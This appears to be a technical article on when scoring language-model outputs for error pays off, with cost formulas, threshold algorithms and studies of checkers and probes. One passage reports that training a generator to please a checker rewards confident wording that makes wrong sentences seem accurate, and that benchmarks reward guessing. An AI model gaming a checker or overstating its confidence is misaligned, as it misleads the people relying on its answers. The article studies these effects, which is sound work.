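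For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. (When these counts vary between prompts, the formula uses the largest number of valid replies and the smallest number of wrong ones.) A calibrated model that misclassifies 15% of the test must then give a wrong date at least 29% of the time. For true-or-false questions, which have one wrong answer each, |V|/|E| is at least 1 and this bound is useless, though Kalai and colleagues prove a different bound for multiple-choice questions.

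The bound doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished assistant. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated in this sense, so δ is large. The researchers argue that δ should be small in base models because ordinary training penalises large values. Further training can make δ larger.

The bound also does not limit a separate checker with other information, because the classifier in the proof is the generator itself, using its own probabilities. A checker with a register of births could reject every wrong date, whatever the generator's error rate. If neither model's training data contained the birthday, a checker without a register could not identify the right date.

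A wrong answer need not have high confidence, because a calibrated model with no information about a birthday spreads its probability over many dates. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, which repeated sampling would flag. Errors with a consistent cause, such as a falsehood that appears often in the training text, are more dangerous. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, when the correct answer is 1. Kalai and colleagues suggest that it miscounts because it processes text in multi-letter tokens. A checker that processes text the same way could make the same mistake, whereas a one-line program would count the letters correctly.

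### What selection leaves behind

A score becomes less useful after a system has used it to select outputs. Suppose the Sydney assistant writes 1,000 sentences, 100 of them wrong, and the checker gives each one a low, medium or high score:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right sentences | 30 | 150 | 720 |
| Wrong sentences | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The error AUROC is 0.84. If the office deletes every sentence with a low score, the error rate falls from 10% to 5.4%, but the AUROC among the remaining sentences is only 0.71. If it also deletes those with medium scores, the error rate falls to 2.7% and the AUROC to 0.5. The checker is no worse than before, but its scores can't help find the 20 errors that remain.

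Rewriting a low-scoring sentence can be worse than deleting it, because the generator may produce new versions until a wrong one scores high. Suppose the assistant answers a question wrongly in 70% of its attempts and, as in the table, 80% of right sentences and 20% of wrong ones score high. If the assistant rewrites its sentence until it scores high, the final version will be wrong 37% of the time, and all of those errors will have high scores.

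Jin and colleagues ran a loop of this kind for five rounds, with each model judging its own answer and using the verdict as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, and at most 6% were corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

Training a generator to get high scores could have a more lasting effect. The training rewards anything that raises the score, including confident wording that makes a sentence seem more accurate than it is. Kalai and colleagues argue that public benchmarks already push developers in this direction. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". They also reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated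 on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but much less so afterwards. The chart fits their argument but doesn't show that benchmarks caused the change.

### A change of domain

Scores that depend on training can also fail when the questions differ from those used in training. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. They measured ranking with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 if the score rejects answers in perfect order from worst to best and 0 if it does no better than chance. The table shows results for short answers by Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three test sets. Both probes are versions of SAPLMA, one of the two best methods in *OpenHalDet*.

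| Training data | Middle-layer probe | Top-layer probe | Whole-answer probability (no training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

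A developer who tested only on familiar data would choose the middle-layer probe over the plain probability, which would be the wrong choice if the questions later changed. The top-layer probe did worse than chance in two of the settings. Of the 11 trained methods in the study, only one beat the plain probability on unfamiliar short answers, and it did so narrowly and in only one setting. On long answers, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, but the plain probability was useless there too. The middle-layer probe's score fell less when a language model judged the answers, though it still dropped by about a fifth to a half on short ones.

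Simple probes trained on each new dataset still worked, so the hidden states do contain information about whether an answer is right. But the pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones changes between datasets. An anomaly score might show the operator that the inputs have changed, though it can't restore the ranking of answers.

Other studies report smaller losses on new data. In *DRIFT* (2026), detectors trained on one of four datasets mostly had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 on the others. *ICR Probe* (2025) reports average drops of 9% to 12% for three probes. A detector in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), fitted to trivia questions and tested unchanged on reading comprehension, had an average AUROC of 0.72, with 0.85 for a Mistral model. Stacey and colleagues found that no two of the earlier studies they surveyed used the same combination of datasets. They also found that 46%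 left out a strong comparison method that needs no training, so a good AUROC on new data in those studies doesn't show that the probe was worth training.

Some of the good results may also come from how researchers built the test sets. *PARALLAX* (2026) includes a control that uses only the surface text. If the control does as well as a probe, differences in wording may explain the probe's success. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, all 22 detectors in the study had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance.

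Changing the generator may reduce performance less than changing the questions, at least for some probes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a probe for a 24B Mistral model worked about as well when trained on examples from Llama 3.1 8B as on the Mistral model's own, with AUROCs within 0.02. This may not hold for separate judges, such as Perplexity Decider, which did far worse on responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than on those from weaker models.

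### How much the remedies help

The simplest remedy is to use a checker from another model family, which reduces shared mistakes but does not eliminate them. In Kim and colleagues' regression on their larger collection, when two models of average accuracy were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time if they had different developers and architectures, and about 54% of the time if they shared both. Chance would give 13%, so most of the agreement above chance remains even between unrelated models.

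Checking in a fresh session is easier still, but it has a smaller effect. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a single review in the session that produced the work scored 27.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A second review in the original session scored clearly lower, at 21.7%. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the comparison with a single review also changed whether the reviewer could see the original request, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a fresh session. The medical models also worked in fresh sessions and still accepted most of their own errors.

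Hiding a model's first answer when it checks its own work can make it accept more errors. Jin and colleagues had each model solve the question again without seeing its first answer, then compared the two answers. In the full test, this method accepted about 90% of wrong answers, compared with 73% for ordinary self-checking on the same measure. In a sample of 1,503 wrong answers, the second attempt was right only 8% of the time and repeated the first error, or one compatible with it, 76% of the time.

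New information helped more, but only when it settled the question. In another test, five of the models judged claims about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when the prompt included the deciding coordinate, and 44% when it included the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. Even with the deciding coordinate, about 40% of the readable verdicts were wrong, so a small model given the right source can still use it incorrectly.

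The researchers built a method called MirageCheck on this idea. The model answers the question again from scratch, then turns the difference between the old and new answers into a narrow question about the image. A fresh session answers that question without seeing either answer. Finally, the model chooses which answer fits the observation, without being told which was the original. Across all datasets, MirageCheck accepted 40% of wrong answers, compared with 59% for the best alternative. (The abstract gives a gain of 14.6 points, but the paper's results by dataset imply 19.4.) In the five-round loop, average accuracy stayed at 41.3% with MirageCheck instead of falling to 38.6%.

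MirageCheck also rejects more right answers than ordinary self-checking does. Its balanced accuracy was higher, at 61% against 56%, but these figures imply that it accepted about 62% of right answers, compared with 84% for self-checking. On the dataset of expert-level medical questions, MirageCheck still accepted fewer wrong answers, but its balanced accuracy was 51.8%, slightly lower than self-checking's.

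## How closely must the score track errors for flagging to pay?

Flagging is worthwhile when repairing the errors it catches saves more than the extra checks cost. That depends on how closely the score tracks errors, but also on the price of a check, the harm an uncaught error does and the number of errors in the outputs.

### The break-even error probability

Let c be the cost of one check, L the loss from an uncaught error, and d the share of errors the check repairs among those it sees. If an output has a probability p of being wrong, accepting it costs pL on average. Checking it costs c plus the average loss from errors the check misses, (1 − d)pL. Checking is cheaper when c + (1 − d)pL < pL, which rearranges to:

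p > c / (dL)

The right-hand side is the break-even error probability. Suppose the Sydney tourist office pays $1 to have someone check a sentence, a wrong sentence costs it $5, and staff fix 90% of the wrong sentences they read. The break-even probability is then 1 / (0.9 × 5), or about 22%, so a sentence with a 30% chance of being wrong is worth checking but one with a 15% chance isn't.

If the check is perfect (d = 1), this is Chow's rule. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, write it as rejecting an observation whenever its chance of error exceeds 1 − t. If its staff checked perfectly, the office would set 1 − t at 1/5. Each rejection has a fixed cost in Chow's model, so the model doesn't need a term for the share of errors the next stage repairs.

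A check can also spoil a right output, as when a tired member of staff "corrects" 1932 to 1923. If this happens to a share h of the right outputs, checking adds an average loss of h(1 − p)L, and the condition becomes:

p > (c/L + h) / (d + h)

With h at 5%, break-even rises from 22% to 26%. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, assumes the error rate after review is the same whether or not the machine was right. Then h = 1 − d, and the rule simplifies to p > c/L + h. If a tenth of reviewed sentences end up wrong, break-even is 30%. Lonkar concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field of a document, because the loss, the review cost and the reviewers' error rate all vary.

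Sometimes the costlier check is a second model whose answer replaces the first one's. For this case, Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the best rule is to call the second model when its chance of being right on the input exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of the call, measured in units of one error. An input that the first model probably gets wrong therefore doesn't justify the call if the second model is just as likely to get it wrong.

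*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a case where the link between score and error matters a great deal. Nine models vote on an answer. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, but in one case in ten a shared failure makes each wrong 90% of the time. The formulas give an error rate of 24% for unanimous votes and 21% for 5–4 votes, so a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time, even during a shared failure, helps most on the unanimous votes. But if the shared failure always misleads the verifier too, it is wrong on 26% of unanimous votes, and checking them would do harm even if it were free. That verifier still cuts the error rate on 5–4 votes from 21% to 3%.

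By the same reasoning, a better check is worth buying only if its extra cost is no more than the loss times the error probability times the extra share of errors repaired, according to *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026). Suppose the office could pay $1.50 for a check that repairs 99% of errors instead of 90%. With L at $5, the extra 50 cents never pays, because it saves only 45 cents even on a sentence that is certain to be wrong. With L at $50, it pays for sentences with more than an 11% chance of error.

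The model also includes failures that the check can't prevent. If a translation program later spoils a fifth of all sentences, whether or not staff checked them, a check is worth a fifth less and the break-even point rises from 22% to 28%.

### A thousand sentences

Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 sentences and 100 are wrong. If the office checks nothing, it loses $500. If it checks everything, it pays $1,000 and still loses $50 on the ten errors staff miss. Without a score, these are the main choices, and the office should check nothing because the base error rate of 10% is below break-even.

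A score lets it check only some of the sentences. Compared with checking nothing, the gain is:

gain = dL × (errors among the flagged) − c × (number flagged)

Here each error among the flagged sentences is worth $4.50 and each check costs $1. Two hundred sentences chosen at random would contain about 20 errors, worth $90, so the office would lose $110. The office would break even if the 200 sentences contained about 45 errors.

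The error AUROC doesn't determine how many errors the 200 lowest-scoring sentences contain, so the calculation needs an assumption about the shape of the scores. The simplest is that the scores of right and wrong outputs follow two normal distributions (bell curves) with equal variance. The distance between their means, in standard deviations, is then:

g = √2 × Φ⁻¹(error AUROC)

Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a standard bell curve with a given share of the area to its left. An AUROC of 0.72 corresponds to a distance of 0.82, and an AUROC of 0.87 corresponds to a distance of 1.59.

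| | AUROC 0.50 | AUROC 0.72 | AUROC 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 200 lowest-scoring | 20 | 45 | 70 |
| Gain from checking those 200 | −$110 | $3 | $116 |
| Best number to check | 0 | 77 | 132 |
| Errors among them | 0 | 23 | 58 |
| Gain at the best number | $0 | $27 | $129 |

The middle column is close to what ordinary scores achieve in recent studies of language models. Such a score catches more than twice as many errors as random selection, but the office barely breaks even if it checks 200 sentences. With the best threshold, it gains $27. With a perfect score, the office would flag exactly the 100 errors and gain $350.

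Flagging beats checking nothing whenever the average error rate among the flagged outputs is above the 22% break-even rate. This can be true even when the office is checking too many outputs. The best threshold is where the next output to be checked has an error probability of exactly 22%. With the better score, sentences beyond the first 132 fall below that, and the next 68 contain only 12 errors. Checking those 68 costs about $13 more than it saves, though checking all 200 is still clearly profitable.

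The condition can also be stated as a ratio, the break-even error rate divided by the base error rate. Here, flagged sentences have to be wrong 2.2 times as often as sentences in general. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of classifiers that can decline to answer, describes a measure called rejection quality that makes a similar comparison between the rejected items and the whole set. The survey warns that this measure favours rejecting very few items. For example, a system that flags only one sentence, and does so correctly, has a very high ratio but gains only $3.50.

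### Why no correlation is high enough in general

It would be convenient to have a rule such as "use the score if its correlation with errors is above 0.3". Under the bell-curve assumption, the correlation between the score and correctness depends on the distance g and the base error rate b:

correlation = g√(b(1 − b)) / √(1 + b(1 − b)g²)

At a base error rate of 10%, an AUROC of 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of 0.24, and 0.87 to 0.43. The same two scores have quite different correlations at other base rates:

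| Error AUROC | Half of outputs wrong | 10% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

When errors are rare, nearly all the variation in scores is among correct outputs, so it can't be due to differences in correctness. The correlation between score and correctness therefore falls as errors become rarer, even if the score separates correct outputs from wrong ones just as well.

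No single cut-off for the correlation can work, because the score's value also depends on how many sentences are wrong. A correlation of 0.24 requires an AUROC of 0.64 when half the sentences are wrong, 0.72 when 10% are, and 0.96 when 1% are. With the office's costs, the score is worth less than $1 when half are wrong (where checking everything already pays), $27 when 10% are, and $11 when 1% are.

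*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives figures for detecting fabricated or garbled citations in scientific papers. On a test set in which 54% of the citations were bad, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 91% of the bad ones and 15% of the good ones, and the correlation between its flags and the labels was 0.755. The researchers consider 2% a realistic rate of bad citations in conference submissions. If Opus 4.7 flagged the same shares of bad and good citations at that rate, the correlation would be about 0.28, and the share of its flags that were right would drop from 87% to 11%.

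Whether 11% is good enough depends on how much a repair is worth relative to a check. Opus 4.7 would produce about nine flags for each bad citation it found, so a repair has to be worth more than nine checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro found only 48% of the bad citations but flagged just 5% of the good ones, or about six flags for each bad citation found. Its correlation is lower at both rates (0.47 and about 0.25), but if a repair is worth between six and nine checks, only Gemini's flags are worth checking. Opus 4.7 becomes the better choice when a repair is worth more than about 13 checks, because each additional bad citation it finds takes about 13 more checks.

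Most of the bad citations in the test set were artificial, and the rates may differ on real ones. The rates also changed over time. Opus 4.7 flagged 7% of the good citations in a May 2026 run and 15% in September. If 2% of citations were bad, that increase would roughly halve the share of its flags that were right. An operator who relies on a hosted model has to repeat the measurement now and then.

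### Rare errors and expensive errors

Suppose the Sydney office's assistant improves until only 10 sentences in 1,000 are wrong. Checking a sentence still breaks even at a 22% chance of error, but that is now 22 times the average. Even with an AUROC of 0.87, only about three sentences in 1,000 are worth checking. They contain about one of the ten errors, and checking them gains $1.50. If the office kept checking 200 sentences, it would catch nearly eight of the ten errors but lose about $165.

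If an error costs $50 instead of $5, break-even falls to 2.2%. At the original 10% error rate, checking everything now gains $3,500 over checking nothing, and so does almost any use of the budget, since even a randomly chosen check gains $3.50 on average. The score's only remaining use is to identify sentences that staff may skip. The table gives the gain over the better of the two simple policies, for 1,000 sentences:

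| Sentences wrong | Loss per error | Best policy without a score | Added by AUROC 0.72 | Added by AUROC 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | check nothing | $27 (77 checked) | $129 (132 checked) |
| 1% | $5 | check nothing | about $0 (none checked) | $1.50 (3 checked) |
| 10% | $50 | check everything | $16 (60 skipped) | $218 (382 skipped) |
| 1% | $50 | check nothing | $44 (83 checked) | $175 (101 checked) |

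A score tends to be most useful when the base error rate is close to break-even. Few outputs are suspicious enough to check when the rate is far below that point, and few are safe enough to skip when it is far above. Rare errors can still be worth looking for if they are expensive, as the last row shows.

These gains are before the cost of the checker. At do Rosario and Atef's prices, either Jev or GPT-6 Astra would cost little compared with a gain of $129, but Astra's $8.93 per thousand claims is about six times the gain of $1.50.

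Testing the score can cost far more. With labels at $1 each and an AUROC of 0.87, the office would recover the cost of a 1,000-label test after about 8,000 sentences if 10% are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the test needs 10,000 labels to include as many errors, and the office would recover its cost after nearly 7 million sentences. Including a larger share of low-scoring sentences in the test would reduce the cost, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

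Calibration is even harder to check. *The Verification Tax* (2026) derives a lower bound on the uncertainty in any calibration measurement made from n randomly chosen labels. The bound is proportional to the cube root of (error rate / n). To measure the calibration error to within half the error rate, the office needs a number of labels that grows with the inverse square of that rate, so going from 10% errors to 1% takes a hundred times as many labels. Of the five public benchmarks it examined, the paper considers only the largest, with 14,042 questions, big enough for reliable comparisons of calibration.

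### The lowest scores decide the gain

With an AUROC of 0.87, the 50 lowest-scoring sentences contain 32 errors, and checking them yields $95 of the possible $129 gain. The AUROC depends heavily on the order of the hundreds of sentences that staff will never read, but that order doesn't affect the gain.

Two invented scores, neither of them bell-shaped, show that a score with a higher AUROC can save less money. The first picks out 60 sentences, 40 of them wrong, and gives all the others the same score. Its AUROC is only 0.69 because most of the sentences are tied, but checking the 60 gains $120. The second ranks 550 correct sentences above the other 450, which include all 100 errors and share one low score. Its AUROC is 0.81, but the office gains nothing by checking the 450 because their error rate is 22%, exactly break-even. If an error cost $50, the second score would be better, since staff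 could skip 550 sentences without missing any errors.

In *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a study of content moderation, a score with a lower AUROC also led to a lower cost. The study compared ways of choosing which of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's labels for short videos a person should review. Reviewing nothing cost $42. Using the probability the model gave to its top answer, which had an AUROC of 0.75, raised the cost to $53. Using a small classifier that combined several signals lowered it to $40, although the classifier's AUROC was only 0.68.

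The dollar figures need correcting, however, because the formula appears to count the saving from each caught error twice, once by leaving out the loss and again by subtracting it. If each saving were counted once, the cost would be $53 only if reviewers caught about 48 errors, and the test set had only 45. A review cost 0.64 times as much as a missed error, so even with the perfect reviewers the formula assumes, 64% of flagged labels must be wrong to break even. The published costs imply that about 24 of the 93 labels flagged by the first score were wrong, and seven or eight of the 20 flagged by the classifier, both well below that threshold. Counting each saving once gives costs of roughly $75 for the first score and $47 for the classifier, so reviewing nothing would have been cheapest.

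The classifier still does better than the score with the better ranking, mainly because it flagged far fewer labels. A stricter threshold would have reduced that score's losses, so the result is better evidence about the choice of threshold than about the ranking at the low end.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability lies. Setting the threshold correctly therefore doesn't require accurate probabilities everywhere. The office doesn't need to know whether a sentence has a 3% or a 12% chance of being wrong, because it accepts the sentence either way.

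Errors in the reported chances do cost money near break-even. If the checker with an AUROC of 0.87 reports half the true chance of error, the office checks only sentences whose true chance exceeds 44%, and the gain falls from $129 to $96. If it reports double the true chance, the gain falls to $95. A weaker score leaves less room for such errors. With an AUROC of 0.72, doubling the chances turns a gain of $27 into a loss of $48. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

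### Where the bell curves mislead

Real scores rarely follow two bell curves, and the departures can raise or lower the gain. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors are falsehoods the generator learned so firmly that they score the same as correct sentences, while the scores of the other 60 stand out clearly. If the overall AUROC is 0.72, the best threshold gains $61, compared with $27 if the scores followed two bell curves with the same AUROC. The 40 hidden errors lower the AUROC, but the office can still find many of the other 60 cheaply. Checking a few more sentences is unlikely to catch most of the hidden errors, though, because they are spread evenly among the correct sentences.

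Tied scores, which are common in stated confidence and semantic entropy, can have the opposite effect. Under the bell curves, the office can place the threshold anywhere, but no threshold can separate outputs that have the same score.

The assumption of equal variance is least reliable when errors are rare, because the result then depends on a few extreme scores. Suppose the scores of wrong sentences are spread 1.5 times as widely as those of right ones, with the AUROC still at 0.87. At a 10% error rate, the best gain rises from $129 to about $165. At 1%, it rises from $1.50 to about $8, and staff catch three of the ten errors instead of one. A developer would need a very large sample to tell which of these two assumptions about spread is right.

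It is safer to count the errors in the flagged sentences, which staff read anyway. The share they find wrong is a direct estimate of the number to compare with break-even, however the scores are distributed. If 30 of the first 100 flagged sentences are wrong, the 95% interval runs from 22% to 40%, so flagging probably pays, though only barely at the low end. To find out whether the office should check more sentences, someone has to label a sample of the accepted sentences just above the threshold and see whether more than 22% are wrong.

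## How do you choose which outputs get the costlier check?

The simplest rule is to escalate every output whose chance of error is above break-even. The tourist office would escalate every sentence with more than a 22% chance of being wrong, however many there are. This works only if the scores are accurate around 22% and the office has enough staff for days when many sentences exceed that threshold.

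If staff can read only 100 sentences a day, the office can instead rank the day's sentences and escalate the 100 with the lowest scores. The scores must rank the sentences well, but they don't need to be calibrated probabilities. However, the office has to hold every sentence until the end of the day, which doesn't work when a visitor is waiting for an answer. A live system can use a threshold from past data, such as the score that a tenth of last week's sentences fell below, though on some days more than 100 sentences will fall below it.

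A fixed number of checks stays the same whether errors are common or rare. When each check costs money, the office should treat 100 as a maximum and stop once another check would cost more than it is expected to save. When staff are on a salary and have nothing else to do, an extra check costs almost nothing, so they may as well read all 100.

Both rules assume that every error costs the same and that the check works equally well on every output. Differences in cost are easy to handle, because the office can rank sentences by expected loss instead of by chance of error. If a wrong closing time costs $50 and a misspelt name costs $1, a closing time with a 10% chance of error (an expected loss of $5) is checked before a name with a 60% chance (60 cents). Differences in how well the check works are harder to handle.

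### Escalating where the check will help

Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that when the check is a larger model whose answer replaces the first model's, the best rule compares the two models' chances of being right. They also showed that the first model's confidence is enough on its own if lower confidence always means a larger gain from calling the larger model. This is true, for example, when the larger model is equally likely to be right on every input, because the gain is then largest where the first model is least likely to be right.

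Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which the two orders can differ: the larger model is a specialist, the reference labels are noisy, or the data have changed since training. Suppose the Sydney office can pass questions to a larger model that specialises in transport, and visitors ask 100 questions of each of these kinds:

| Questions about | Assistant's confidence | Assistant right | Larger model right | Right answers gained by 100 calls |
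|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry times | 0.60 | 60% | 95% | 35 |
| Harbour history | 0.50 | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| The best view | 0.30 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| The new metro station | 0.90 | 60% | 90% | 30 |

The larger model does worse than the assistant on history because it doesn't specialize in history. Neither model can do well on the question about the best view, because the reference answer is largely a matter of taste. The assistant is overconfident about the metro station, which opened after the assistant was trained.

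Without any calls, the assistant gets 200 of the 400 questions right. If the office can make 200 calls and forwards the questions with the lowest confidence, it sends the ones about views and history, and the number of right answers falls to 190. Forwarding the ones about ferries and the metro instead gives 265 right answers, more than the 255 it would get by forwarding all 400 questions.

It is hard to know how well the larger model will do without calling it. Working with image classifiers, Jitkrittum and colleagues ran both models once on a labelled sample and trained a tiny network to predict, from the first model's output probabilities, how much a call to the larger model would help. In one test, the larger model was trained on every dog picture in the training set but only a few per cent of the other pictures. Routing by confidence sent it many pictures of other things, while the learned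 rule sent mostly dogs and was more accurate for the same number of calls. The learned rule also did better when the researchers randomised the training labels of some classes, and when classes that were rare in training became common in the test. It gained little or nothing over confidence when the larger model was good across all classes. In a variant of the dog test, one of the learned rules fitted its training data well but failed on new pictures, even though the network was tiny.

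Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, applied the idea to language models by choosing which multiple-choice questions to escalate from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters to the version with 70 billion. A much smaller model read only the question and predicted how likely the 70B model was to be right. A simple classifier combined this prediction with the probabilities that the 13B model gave each option at its various layers. The classifier matched the accuracy of escalating the 20% of questions with the lowest ordinary confidence, but it escalated only 9% to 18%, depending on the question set, which cut total computation by 6% to 29%. Part of the reduction came from the extra information about the 13B model. On two of the five question sets, the classifier did slightly better without any prediction about the 70B model.

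### Accepting, rejecting or checking

Some systems can also reject an output without checking it, as when the office deletes a sentence. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, derive the best rule for this case. They assume that the costlier check is always right and that the score w is the true chance that the output is right. If a is the cost of accepting a wrong output and b the cost of rejecting a right one, both measured in checks, the expected costs are:

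checking: 1

accepting: a(1 − w)

rejecting: b × w

The best policy chooses the option with the lowest cost at each score w. Checking costs no more than rejecting when w is at least 1/b, and no more than accepting when w is at most 1 − 1/a. The policy therefore rejects outputs that score below 1/b, accepts those that score above 1 − 1/a, and checks those in between.

Suppose a check costs the office $1, sending out a wrong sentence costs $5, and deleting a right one costs $2, because the visitor misses something useful. The office should then delete sentences that score below 0.5, check those from 0.5 to 0.8, and accept the rest. If deleting a right sentence cost only $1.20, the lower threshold would rise to 0.83, above the upper one, so no score would justify a check. The office would delete everything below about 0.81 and accept everything else.

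The average cost per output under the best policy is:

V = average of min{1, a(1 − w), b × w}

This formula shows why calibration isn't enough. Take 1,000 sentences, 900 of them right, and three checkers:

- One is the calibrated checker from earlier that scores every sentence 0.9. With it, the cheapest option is always to accept, which costs $500.
- Another scores 850 sentences 0.98, 50 sentences 0.70 and 100 sentences 0.32, and is also perfectly calibrated. Accepting the first group costs $85, checking the next costs $50 and deleting the last costs $64, for a total of $199.
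- A third gives half the sentences 0.99 and the other half 0.01, at random. The office accepts 50 wrong sentences and deletes 450 right ones, which costs $1,150.

Kiyani and colleagues use "sharpness" for how often scores are close to 0 or 1. A checker saves money only if it is both sharp and calibrated. The checker that always outputs 0.9 is calibrated but not sharp, and the random one has the opposite problem.

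### Adjusting the thresholds as outputs arrive

In practice, an operator rarely has calibrated scores, and the outputs change over time. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that starts with a guess at the two thresholds and corrects them after every check. The operator sets two targets: the share of wrong outputs that the system may accept, α, and the share of right outputs that it may reject, β. For each new output, the algorithm does the following:

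1. If the score is between the thresholds, it orders a check.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold or below the lower one, it usually accepts or rejects the output, but with a small probability it orders a check anyway.
3. If a check finds a wrong output, it moves the upper threshold. If a check finds a right output, it moves the lower one.

The size of the move depends on where the output scored. For a wrong output, the change in the upper threshold is:

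above the threshold: + η(1 − α)/q

at or below the threshold: − ηα/q

Here η is a step size, and q is the probability that the algorithm checks that output. Suppose η is 0.01, the target α is 10%, the upper threshold is 0.80, and the algorithm checks a random tenth of the outputs it would otherwise accept. If one of these checks finds a wrong sentence that scored 0.93, the threshold rises by 0.01 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.09, to 0.89. A wrong sentence in the middle range, where q is 1, lowers the threshold by 0.001.

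These moves cancel out when the system meets its target. If 10 out of 100 wrong sentences score above the threshold, the random checks find one of them on average and raise the threshold by 0.09. The other 90 lower it by 0.09 in total. Dividing by q makes the one sentence that staff found count as ten, to include the nine they didn't find. The lower threshold works in reverse and falls when a random check finds a right output among the rejected ones.

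Without the random checks, the system would eventually stop checking sentences. Staff would find wrong sentences only in the middle range, and each one would lower the upper threshold, which nothing could raise again. Meanwhile, the correct sentences in the middle range would raise the lower threshold until the two thresholds met.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the algorithm keeps close to both targets whatever the scores are like and however the outputs change, even if later outputs depend on earlier decisions. With probability 1 − δ, the share of wrong outputs accepted exceeds α by no more than:

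(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq)

N is the number of wrong outputs so far, and q is now the lowest checking probability. This allowance shrinks slowly. With the settings above and δ at 10%, it is still 10 percentage points after 10,000 wrong sentences, so the theorem guarantees only that the system accepts no more than 20% of the wrong sentences. If a tenth of sentences are wrong, it takes 100,000 sentences to reach 10,000 wrong ones.

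The algorithm did much better than this in experiments. At targets of 5% and 20% on mathematics problems, both error rates ended within one percentage point of the target. But the researchers used different step sizes or starting thresholds for different difficulty levels and targets. An operator who can't tune these settings may see larger deviations.

### Results on Sudoku and mathematics

In the Sudoku experiment, GPT-4o-mini filled in small 4×4 grids one digit at a time. DeepSeek-Chat, the checker, scored each move, and the costlier check was a program that compared the move with the solution. The researchers set α and β to the same value:

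| Policy | Checks per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 0 | 33.6% |
| Target of 20% | 0.76 | 36.2% |
| Target of 10% | 1.24 | 39.0% |
| Target of 5% | 2.06 | 42.1% |
| Target of 1% | 2.87 | 43.1% |
| Check every move | 5.32 | 44.2% |

With a target of 1%, the algorithm solved nearly as many puzzles as checking every move, with 46% fewer checks. Kiyani and colleagues compared it only with checking everything and checking nothing, but their figures can be used for a rough comparison with random escalation. An operator who checked every move in a random 54% of the puzzles, and left the rest to the checker, would use the same 2.87 checks on average and solve about 39%. Choosing moves by score therefore raises the share of puzzles solved by about 4 percentage points here.

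On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, the benefit was smaller. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 when it checked everything. Accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the number of checks, as it would with random escalation of whole problems. The checker's scores were less decisive on these problems and had an error AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.88 on easy ones.

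These checks were also better than most operators could get, because the Sudoku program had the solution and GPT-4o, which checked the mathematics, had the correct answer. Checks used in practice make mistakes, which the theory doesn't account for.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all outputs, because the algorithm uses only the score. The tourist office could meet a 10% target overall while accepting 2% of the wrong sentences about history and 40% of the wrong ones about ferries. If ferry times matter more, the office needs separate thresholds for them and enough checks on them to set those thresholds.

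### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An operator who prefers to set a threshold once, from a labelled sample, can use a conformal method. These methods guarantee an average error rate on new outputs without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, used one to check the citations of AI systems that answer questions from the scientific literature. A model with 3 billion parameters scored how well each cited passage supported the claim attached to it. The aim was to flag at least a chosen share of the unsupported citations, 1 − α, as follows:

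1. Collect n citations that people have labelled unsupported.
2. Score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
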